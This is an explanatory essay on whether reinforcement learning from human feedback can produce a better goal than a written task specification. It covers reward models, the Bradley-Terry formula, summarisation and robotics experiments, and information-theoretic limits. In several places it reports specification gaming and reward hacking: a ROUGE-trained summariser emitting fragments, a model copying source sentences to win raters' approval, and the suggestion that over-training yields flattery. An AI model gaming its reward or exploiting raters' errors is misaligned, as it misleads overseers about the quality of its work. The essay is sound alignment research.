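# Whether learning from human feedback can exceed the quality of the task specification

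## What a task specification is and how human feedback is used in its place

A task specification states what the people training an AI system want it to do. It can be an instruction, a set of principles, a rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring the output), or a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a score, which the system is trained to increase). For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good specification, so a common approach is to have people judge the system's output and train the system on their judgements. It is disputed whether this can give the system a better goal than anyone has managed to write down, or whether it only replaces a vague written goal with vague human judgements.

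Specifying a task is difficult even when people agree on what they want. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that even with one person, whose preferences are clear and never change, a subtly wrong specification can lead to unacceptable results if the system pursues it rigidly. The problem remains unsolved, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for capturing intent in a specification among the field's research priorities.

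### A team that wants a good summary

Suppose a team wants a system that writes good summaries of long posts from an internet forum. They can name some qualities of a good summary, such as accuracy and brevity, but they cannot say how much of one they would give up for the other.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible in their own judgement. They hired raters, people who judge a system's outputs to produce training data, and gave them an instruction sheet with six qualities to look for: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities near the top of the list were to count for more. The researchers wrote in the same sheet that they had no firm rules for trading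 one quality against another, and that raters would learn how to do this through practice.

In one of their sample posts, a young man is nervous about a first date at the beach the next day and wants advice. In his own summary, he mentions three years in a relationship, says he is terrified, and asks what to bring. A model's summary leaves out the relationship, keeps the cycling trip to the beach, and describes him as nervous and excited. Most readers could probably pick a favourite in a few seconds, but few could have written down beforehand the rule they used.

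The team's intent is what they want, whether or not they have managed to say it. The instruction sheet is a specification of that intent, but it is underspecified because it leaves open choices the team cares about. A specification can also be misspecified, meaning that it misdescribes what the team wants. For example, a sheet that told raters always to prefer the longer summary would be misspecified.

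### Ideal, design and revealed specification

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes a distinction that Ortega and Maini drew in 2018, writing for DeepMind. The "ideal specification" is what the designer intended, and the "design specification" is what the designer actually implements. A third level, the "revealed specification", is the behaviour people observe once the system is running.

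Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the ideal, design and revealed specifications with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully captures what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time without anything breaking. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. The formula is a measurable proxy for the intended goal, and the designer may first learn what it leaves out from the robot's behaviour.

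Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of formulas that measure how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used a ROUGE score as the reward function for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The ROUGE-1 score on news articles rose from 38.30 to 41.16, the best of all the models tested. But when people rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five people rating each summary, readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary, of an article about a Formula 1 race, trailed off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.00, against 41.58 for the summary from the model not trained on ROUGE.

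*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour like this, which satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Paulus and his co-authors partly fixed the problem by combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary training to predict the words of human-written summaries. Readability rose to 7.04, while the ROUGE-1 score fell to 39.87. They knew the lower-scoring model was better only because they had asked people.

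### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

If people have to check the result anyway, their judgements can also supply the goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human judgements, and train the system to score well on it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in that people define and refine the objective while the system learns, instead of a designer fixing it in advance.

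The procedure starts with a language model that can already do the task to some degree. Stiennon and colleagues took a model trained to predict text and trained it further on summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected comparisons, which are raters' judgments of which of two outputs is better. For each post, they took summaries from several sources, including the current model and the original author, and showed raters two at a time. Before reading the post, the rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would have missed. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

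People can give feedback in forms other than comparisons. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) survey demonstrations, corrections and comments in ordinary language, and argue that comparisons are a very limited way to express oneself. Developers favour comparisons partly because people are good at making them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, and so asked them to pick the best of four outputs.

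The next step turns comparisons into scores. The reward model reads a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with what raters chose, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose summary A has a reward of 2 and summary B has a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula predicts that A wins about 1/1.37, or 73%, of the time. The prediction is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

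Training uses the formula to infer the unknown rewards from the raters' known choices. It adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more.

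Only the difference between two rewards affects the prediction of which summary raters will prefer. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward of 2 therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the summary to one with a reward of 1, and both may be poor.

The formula also makes assumptions about people, two of which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) single out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. The first is that preferences depend only on the difference between two scores. The second is that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Real preferences violate both assumptions. A rater may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

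In the last step the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model has only learned from outputs of a familiar kind. The quantity that training raises is then

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the summary, and β sets how heavily drift counts. Raheja and Pochhi give the known solution: a perfectly trained model would produce each summary with a probability proportional to p_start × exp(r/β).

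Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(20), or about 485 million. The formula expects raters to split 73 to 27 at that gap, but a perfectly trained model would almost always produce A rather than B. Training can stop well short of that point, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they compared a trained model with the theoretical optimum on a simpler task. Still, optimisation can turn mild preferences into strong tendencies in the model, and it will amplify mild errors in the same way.

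Newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. RLHF and related methods are now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places them between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and says they are used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

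### Where error can enter

The team's intent now passes through a written specification, the raters' judgements and a reward model before it shapes the finished system's behaviour, and errors can enter at each step.

In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained model took 71% of its sentences whole from the source when summarising Reddit posts, and 98% when summarising news articles. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. The raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, and they liked the first three sentences of the post, pasted in unchanged, even better. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying because it is a fast way to confirm accuracy,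 and concluded that the raters had not been judging the quality the model was meant to learn. A gap in the instructions and a shortcut by the raters produce much the same model, so we cannot tell from the model alone which one caused the copying.

The follow-up project put a great deal of effort into this link. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Raters ended up agreeing with researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Raters could hardly be expected to do much better, since the researchers who wrote the instructions often disagreed among themselves.

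Good judgements can still produce a flawed reward model, because the model learns from a limited number of comparisons and then scores summaries that no rater has seen. In one test, people improved summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, other human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model favored longer summaries more than the human judges did.

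The last step can also produce unwanted behaviour. The trained summarisers wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained only on human-written examples. Too much training against a reward model can also make summaries worse while their scores still rise, which is called over-optimisation (discussed in a later section). Some errors are unrelated to judgement, such as a bug in the 2019 project that at one point flipped the sign of the reward.

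### Four things that feedback might exceed

Whether learning from feedback can "exceed the specification" depends on the standard of comparison. It may do better than the written instruction, a hand-coded reward function, the individual person who demonstrates the task or rates the output, or the rater's considered judgement, which is what that person would conclude with all the relevant information and enough time. The summary project is relevant to each comparison in a different way.

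The written instruction is the easiest specification to exceed. The instruction sheet left open the trade-offs between its six qualities, and each comparison settles one of them in a particular case. A reward model that predicts the comparisons has therefore learned something the sheet lacks. This does not show that it learned what the team wanted, and Stiennon and colleagues did not test a model that had only the sheet.

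For summarisation, at least, there is direct evidence that a learned reward model works clearly better than ROUGE, a hand-coded reward function. The researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, using ROUGE in one condition and the learned reward model in another. As the selection became stricter, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned model.

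People also preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to those of the original Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. This fits a general limit of imitation: Kaufmann and colleagues note that methods which infer a goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator. The comparison has limited weight, though, because the posters were quickly writing a line or two for a forum and had never seen the six criteria, so their summaries were not their best work. There is less evidence that a model trained on feedback can exceed the raters who give it. Agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77% when they took the majority verdict of three raters, so pooled feedback can be somewhat better than the individual judgements in it.

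Considered judgement is the hardest standard, because nobody collects it in bulk. The project's researchers agreed with each other on roughly 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have brought out facts that one of them had missed, or one of them may have given way. Either way, the quick verdicts in a training set differ from the verdicts people reach after reflection, so a model can satisfy the quick verdicts and still fall short of considered judgement. Raters overwhelmingly preferred the 2019 copying model's output to that of human writers, but the researchers who built the model did not think it had learned what they meant by quality.

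Later sections sort each result by these four standards, since a method can meet one and fail another. There are four views on whether feedback can exceed the specification. Some researchers hold that people can recognise a good result that they could not have described, as when raters in a 2017 experiment taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Krakovna and colleagues accept that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. Sceptics reply that feedback is limited by the judgement of those who give it, and Kaufmann and colleagues record the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in that judgement. Other researchers want systems to keep learning the goal through continued interaction and to treat any stated objective as evidence of what people want. Rudner and Toner describe a method named inverse reward design that treats objectives this way. Still others hold that people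 must first settle their goals and write them down. Metz and colleagues give this view some support by observing that there may be no true reward function to learn where preferences are subjective and inconsistent.

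## The view that people can recognise what they cannot describe

The optimistic view starts from the fact that people can often tell which of two things is better without being able to make the better one or say what makes it better. If that holds for the tasks people give to AI systems, raters' judgements contain information about the goal that the written specification lacks. A system trained on those judgements could learn a better goal than anyone wrote down.

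*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme at DeepMind based on this idea. The programme separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A reward model does the first using the user's feedback, and reinforcement learning does the second. One of the programme's two assumptions is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can learn what others want, and machine learning works well for other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Some intentions may have no precise formal statement, in which case learning is the only way to specify them.

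The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues borrow an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. One example is finding a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once, when only some pairs of towns have a road between them. There are about 60 million billion possible orders, but anyone can check a proposed trip by looking up 20 roads. Computer scientists widely believe that, for many problems of this kind, no method of finding a solution is nearly as easy as checking one.

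The same assumption explains why feedback might take a system further than imitation. Someone demonstrating a task has to know which actions lead to a good result, whereas an evaluator only has to look at the result. The learning algorithm then has to determine which earlier actions contributed to it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won that game, even though nobody could have demonstrated the move.

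Leike and colleagues admit that evaluating behaviour is not always easier than producing it. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, although they think judging becomes easier than answering once the user also asks for an explanation. People also cannot directly evaluate machine code, or an action whose effects appear years later, so in such cases the programme relies on AI to help the evaluator. They do not guarantee that any of this will work. They offer a small proof that a correct reward function exists. If any acceptable behaviour is possible, a function that rewards only acceptable behaviour will produce it. But defining that function requires a complete list of what is acceptable, which nobody has.

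Even if judging is easier than doing, it may not be easier than describing, which leaves a gap in the argument as it applies to specifications. In the puzzle of the 20 towns, the person who checks the trip works from a one-sentence description that is already complete, so the check adds nothing to the goal. To exceed a specification, raters must be able to recognise something that it leaves out. The claim that they can is common in the recent literature. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) refers to goals that are "easier for humans to compare than to specify directly", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces RLHF on the ground that the behaviour people want from a language model is hard to write as a simple numerical function.

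### Recent defences

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the most careful recent defence of this view, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why developers train a reward model when they could train the language model directly on the comparisons. By a standard theorem of information theory, processing data cannot create information, so neither the reward model nor the outputs that the language model generates for scoring can contain more about raters' preferences than the comparisons did. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same model under idealised conditions, but in practice training a reward model first usually works better.

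They tested several explanations, using the Reddit summarisation task from the previous section. The best supported was the "generation-verification gap": a rule for recognising a good summary may be simpler than a rule for writing one, and so easier to learn from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the writing rules that score best under some simple rule for judging summaries.

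This helps the optimists less than it may seem to, because it explains only how a system can make better use of its feedback. Anything the system learns about the goal beyond the specification must still come from the raters or from what the model had already learned (a later section discusses the second possibility).

Other recent work finds that language models, like people, can be better at judging outputs than at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned to check round trips like the one above accurately but could not find them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model using comparisons between its outputs. The trained models beat their starting versions 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. These results concern the gap between a model's ability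 to judge and its ability to produce, so they leave open whether a human judgement contains more than a human description.

Leike has continued to defend the idea. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described the principle that evaluation should be easier than generation as a common theme of research on supervising AI. His January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* is the most optimistic he has been about alignment, but it also reports that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult tasks whose results are hard to evaluate reliably, and made little progress. Leike does not know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels do not benefit from reasoning. For some areas of research, he suggests writing a careful rubric, training against it and then refining it, which again relies heavily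 on written specification.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

If the extra information has to come from raters, it matters what raters contributed in the experiments that made the view popular. Christiano, Leike and colleagues reported the best known of these in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's.

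The agent begins by acting at random. From time to time, the software shows a rater two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The rater picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". A reward model learns from the answers through a modified Bradley-Terry formula, which scores each clip by adding up the scores of its moments and allows for a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. Meanwhile, the agent trains to raise its predicted score, so raters keep seeing its most recently learned behaviour.

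For most tasks the raters were contractors, who received one or two sentences about each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. They were told that a running robot called Cheetah should move to the right as fast as possible. For the Atari video games, they first played each game for five minutes.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons of short clips were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward, the reward function that came with the task. Christiano and colleagues also tried synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In most games, human feedback did about as well as synthetic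 feedback that used 40% fewer labels. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspect this is because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

These results were impressive for 2017, but they mostly test whether feedback can convey a goal that somebody has already written down. In Cheetah, for example, the goal is to run to the right, which was clear without human raters.

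The backflip is a better test because the task came without a reward function. The researchers themselves compared clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and after 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this result with that of a reward function the team spent two hours writing. The function multiplied a measure of backward roll by a sum that included small bonuses for height, joint movement and backward slide. It also produced a backflip, but OpenAI judged it much less elegant.

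Nine hundred answers with two options each contain at most 900 bits, about enough to store 112 characters of plain text. The feedback was valuable because each answer concerned a choice that had come up in the robot's behaviour, whereas a written description has to anticipate such choices. This is the strongest example in favour of the optimists, but it is informal, since the people who judged the two backflips had built the winning method and no independent raters scored them. The researchers also gave the feedback themselves, so there could be no misunderstanding between the person who wanted the backflip and the person who judged it.

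The timing of the labels also mattered. In one variant of the experiment, the reward model learned only from labels collected at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The labels were synthetic, so human error cannot be the cause. Each label was correct for the clips it covered, but the reward model learned only part of the goal because those clips all came from early play.

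### Better goals and easier goals

In some of the 2017 tasks, agents trained on feedback did better than agents trained on the true reward. The details suggest a more modest conclusion than the one optimists want.

Enduro is a racing game that rewards the player for passing other cars. An agent that drives at random seldom passes anyone, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. When neither of two clips earns any reward, the synthetic labeller declares a tie. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the game's own reward with the standard algorithm. Giving credit for steps towards a goal, which researchers call reward shaping, made the same goal easier to learn. A different algorithm, DQN, reached similar results from the game's own reward.

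In the robotics tasks, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. A program had produced those labels from the true reward, so the improvement could not have come from human insight. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was slightly better shaped.

Human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback on one task, Ant, which involves a robot with several legs. The researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn. The hand-written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The gain therefore seems to have come from a good instruction, which the raters applied more flexibly than the hand-written reward did.

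Two features of the design limit all these comparisons. The researchers measured success by the true reward, so any departure from it counted as a loss and the test could not detect a goal better than the true reward. The results with human raters also came from a single run per task, while the other results were averages of three or five runs. Repeated runs in reinforcement learning often differ a good deal, so a single run is weak evidence for a small advantage.

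### Comparisons and numerical scores

If people can recognise good behaviour without being able to describe it, that is also a reason to ask them to compare behaviours rather than score them. Leike and colleagues observe that people generally do poorly when they train agents with numerical rewards, partly because the number they give depends on how well the agent has been doing. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for the same reason Ziegler and colleagues later did, and found that consistency improved most for the robots and for new behaviours like the backflip.

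They also tested whether comparisons help the learning algorithm, using synthetic feedback so that human inconsistency could not affect the results. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, where the software had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better. Comparisons therefore help partly because people give them more consistently than scores, and partly because the algorithm learns better from them on some tasks.

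Clip length also mattered, because raters needed some time just to understand what was happening. The system learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest clips that did not waste the raters' time. People recognise good behaviour only when they have seen enough of it, as the failure in Qbert also suggests.

### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method, previously used on robots, to writing, where no true reward is available. Raters preferred summaries by the larger of their two feedback-trained models to the original posters' own about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. Raters also gave the top mark of 7 for overall quality to 45% of that model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' and 20% of those by an equally large model trained only to imitate the posters.

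The researchers took human-written summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, so that actions were attributed to the wrong person. The larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time, although the instruction sheet had asked for accuracy without giving a rule for spotting swapped roles. The reward model had also been trained only on Reddit posts, yet on news articles it agreed with raters' choices 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which raters agreed with one another. It could hardly have been expected to do much better, but raters still disagreed about roughly a third of the pairs.

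The project does not show that judging takes less effort than doing. Raters spent thousands of hours making the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to train a rival model on an equivalent amount of carefully written summaries. An hour spent writing excellent summaries might have taught a model as much as an hour spent comparing them.

In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language models meant to follow instructions in general. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike reports that this took about 50,000 human comparisons and some 300,000 training episodes. These numbers struck him as small, since people could have labelled every episode by hand, and he concluded that a moderate amount of training can make a model of that size much better aligned. InstructGPT used fewer comparisons than the published summarisation dataset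 contains, even though its task was far broader. Users can ask such a system for almost anything, so no list of six qualities will cover every request, and raters have to supply more of the specification themselves.

### How well experts write reward functions

The optimists' case is stronger if people are bad at writing reward functions by hand, and there is some evidence that they are. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a very simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination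 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

More than half of them (53%) chose numbers that failed to encode the goal. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These numbers seem to rank sensibly how pleasant each state is, but the best strategy under them is to drink forever and never eat. The food can be nine steps from the water, and the chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is 0.9 to the ninth power, or 39%. An agent that becomes thirsty on the way loses a point for each step back while hungry and thirsty, whereas one that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 for most steps.

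The usual cause was that participants ranked the states by how good they seemed, which 83% did. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up rewards over time. Many also fitted their rewards to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who could have made this mistake, 15 had passed over one of their own earlier reward functions that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

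This study does not show that people cannot describe what they want, although optimists can cite it. The goal fits in one sentence, and a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward. Nearly all the participants added something to it anyway, so the failure was in translating a clear goal into numbers. The study also had no group that taught the agent by comparing clips, so we do not know whether raters would have done better. The participants, most of them students, had an hour.

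People who write formulas may not be the only ones who make this error. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts who gave feedback directly to an agent were short-sighted in the same way. In *On Specification Data*, a 2025 talk, Booth argued that the usual way of learning a reward function from comparisons also misrepresents how people express preferences.

### When behaviour gets close to the target

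Recognition should be easiest when the differences are large. A beginner can tell a fall from a jump, but needs training to judge which of two good jumps is better. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple tested something close to this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated walking robot to stand, walk and run, with ten rounds of feedback for each task. Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. A second set of agents learned from synthetic labels, which a program derived from the task's hand-written reward function. The table gives each agent's score as a share of the score achieved by an agent trained directly on that reward function.

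| Task | People, after first round | Program, after first round | People, after last round | Program, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

People were the better teachers at first, when the robot was mostly flailing, but had become the worse ones by the end. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find labelling harder as behaviour approaches the target.

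Metcalf and colleagues' other measurements do not fit this conclusion well. If the choices had become harder, people should have disagreed more. Instead, agreement rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the paper remarks that choosing seems to have become easier. The agents trained by people did score lower, but the score was the hand-written reward, the same function that had produced the program's labels. If the raters shared a slightly different idea of good standing, their agents would have lost points however clearly the raters saw the clips. The study therefore cannot show whether the raters failed to see differences between the clips or judged them by a different standard.

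The walking robot, for example, learned from human feedback to run, with both feet off the ground. For this task, Metcalf and colleagues had reused the 2017 instructions, which asked for movement to the right and then for height. Running satisfies both criteria. The raters may therefore have followed their instructions, in which case the fault lies in the specification that feedback was supposed to improve on.

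After the first round, the researchers trained agents only on the pairs about which people agreed most. These agents did worse at standing and walking than agents trained on a random selection of pairs, scoring 0.56 on walking compared with 0.87. This also favours the optimists, because disagreement among raters apparently contains useful information about which differences are small.

### The results under the four standards

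The backflip is the clearest case of learning from feedback exceeding the written instruction, because the word "backflip" leaves almost everything about the movement open and people's comparisons supplied the missing detail. The role-swapping test suggests the same for summaries. The 2017 benchmark tasks add little evidence, and the Ant result supports the value of better instructions.

Learned rewards have done best against hand-coded reward functions, which they can exceed in two different ways. In the game Enduro, human raters produced a reward that was easier to learn from, but a better algorithm could erase that advantage. The learned reward's advantage over ROUGE is more lasting, because a better algorithm would not fix the ROUGE formula.

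Among individual people, the summarisers outperformed only hurried Reddit users, and the backflip had no human demonstrator for comparison. Every experiment in this section without a true reward measured success by human judgement, so none of these experiments could have shown that a system's judgement was better than its raters'.

The contractors in 2017 had a few seconds per comparison and instructions to consider only what they saw in the clip, so their choices did not test considered judgement. When OpenAI announced the backflip result, it acknowledged that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours look correct.

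## The view that feedback is limited by the judgement of those who give it

Sceptics start from OpenAI's remark about the evaluator's intuition. They argue that a system trained on people's judgements also learns the flaws in those judgements, and that neither more data nor a better algorithm will remove them. They can still accept that people recognise things they never wrote down.

### The information argument

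Call a person's intent U, the judgement she forms about some outputs H, and the labels she gives Y. Intent shapes judgement, and judgement shapes labels. Mutual information, written I(U;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about U. Along a chain like this one it can fall but never rise:

I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;H)

Swamy and colleagues applied the same theorem to reward models. The sceptics apply it one step earlier, to the raters. If a rater does not notice that a summary gets a date wrong, her label holds no trace of the fact that she would have minded. A learner with no other source on her intent cannot know more about it than the labels contain. (Language models do have another source, in everything they read before the feedback began, which a later section takes up.)

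The argument is sound, but it does not stop feedback from beating a written instruction. Call the instruction T. For a learner that has both the text and the labels,

I(U;T,Y) = I(U;T) + I(U;Y|T)

The last term is the information about U that the labels add to the text. It is never negative, so I(U;T,Y) is at least as large as I(U;T).

Suppose a user wants a summary that is either long or short and either formal or casual, with all four combinations equally likely. Identifying the one she wants takes 2 bits of information, and her instruction, which mentions only length, gives 1. If a rater picks the right tone 80% of the time, a single comparison adds 0.28 bits, and the total approaches 2 bits as comparisons with independent errors accumulate. A rater who never considers tone adds nothing. The sceptics' reasoning therefore allows feedback to exceed the written instruction, but not the judgement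 of the person giving it.

The guarantee holds only if the learner keeps access to the written specification. Stiennon and colleagues gave their reward model posts and summaries but not the instruction sheet, so the instructions influenced the model only as far as raters applied them.

Informative labels also don't guarantee good performance. A rater who has mixed up the two buttons, and so always chooses the summary she likes less, gives labels that contain exactly as much information as a careful rater's. A learner that knew about the mix-up could use them just as well, but one that didn't would be trained to write what she dislikes. An ideal decision-maker never loses by receiving more information, because it can interpret the information correctly or ignore it. Real reward models rely on a formula for how people choose, and if the formula is wrong, extra labels can make the result worse.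 Counting bits also doesn't measure importance, since one bit about whether a patient wants to hear of a dangerous drug interaction matters more than a dozen about tone.

### A lower limit on error

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, puts a numerical limit on how much information about the intent human feedback can carry. Cao treats the person as a communication channel with two stages, forming a judgement and expressing it. Each stage can pass only a limited number of bits about the intent, and the stage with the lower capacity limits the whole channel. Cao expects this to be the first stage in most cases.

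Take the simplest case, with M equally likely intents, each of which calls for a different action, and any wrong action counting as complete failure. Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects missing information with error, then gives

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

where C is the capacity of the channel in bits. With 1,024 possible intents, log₂ M is 10. A channel that passes 4 bits leaves an error rate of at least 50%, and an error rate of 10% would require at least 8 bits. Cao also derives an upper limit on the error from the same capacity, but at 4 bits the capacity term alone exceeds 100%, so only the lower limit is informative here.

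The number of training labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels cannot get a system past the limit. This follows in the setting Cao analyses, where every decision concerns a new intent and the learner receives one feedback signal about it. A team training a summariser, however, collects thousands of labels about an intent that stays roughly the same. If the errors in those labels are independent, the information accumulates and the limit disappears. For example, three signals of 4 bits each could carry up to 12 bits.

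Feedback is still limited by the rater's judgement if every label reflects the same error. When a rater has misunderstood the task, all her labels depend on the same flawed judgement, H, so a thousand of them contain no more information about the intended goal, U, than H does. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for errors that recur than for errors that vary from label to label.

Cao further suggests that once a model has learned all it can about the intent from the labels, more training fits it to the raters' quirks, and that this may explain why models flatter people or exploit their reward functions. This is an interpretation of the mathematics, and Cao did not measure the capacity of any actual rater but lists doing so as a priority for future work.

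### Errors that more data does not remove

If each of 101 raters has an independent 30% chance of getting a comparison wrong, the majority will be wrong less than once in 10,000 comparisons. But if 70% of people share a misconception, such as that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and the two answers differ on this point, the majority will favour the false answer with the same near certainty. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and more likely to be wrong in the second. Stiennon and colleagues got a modest gain from pooling three raters, which suggests that some of their raters' errors were independent.

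In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases an argument on raters' systematic errors, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If the errors follow a pattern, a good learner will find it, because it helps to predict the labels. A perfect model of the labels would therefore give high scores in the cases where people tend to be fooled. Improving the reward model makes it match the raters' judgements more closely, but doesn't bring those judgements any closer to what the raters want.

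Yudkowsky contrasts learning goals from feedback with learning facts. A system with a false belief about the world will make predictions that fail, and training on those failures will correct the belief. Training cannot correct a goal in this way if the goal agrees with the labels during training but departs from the intent elsewhere.

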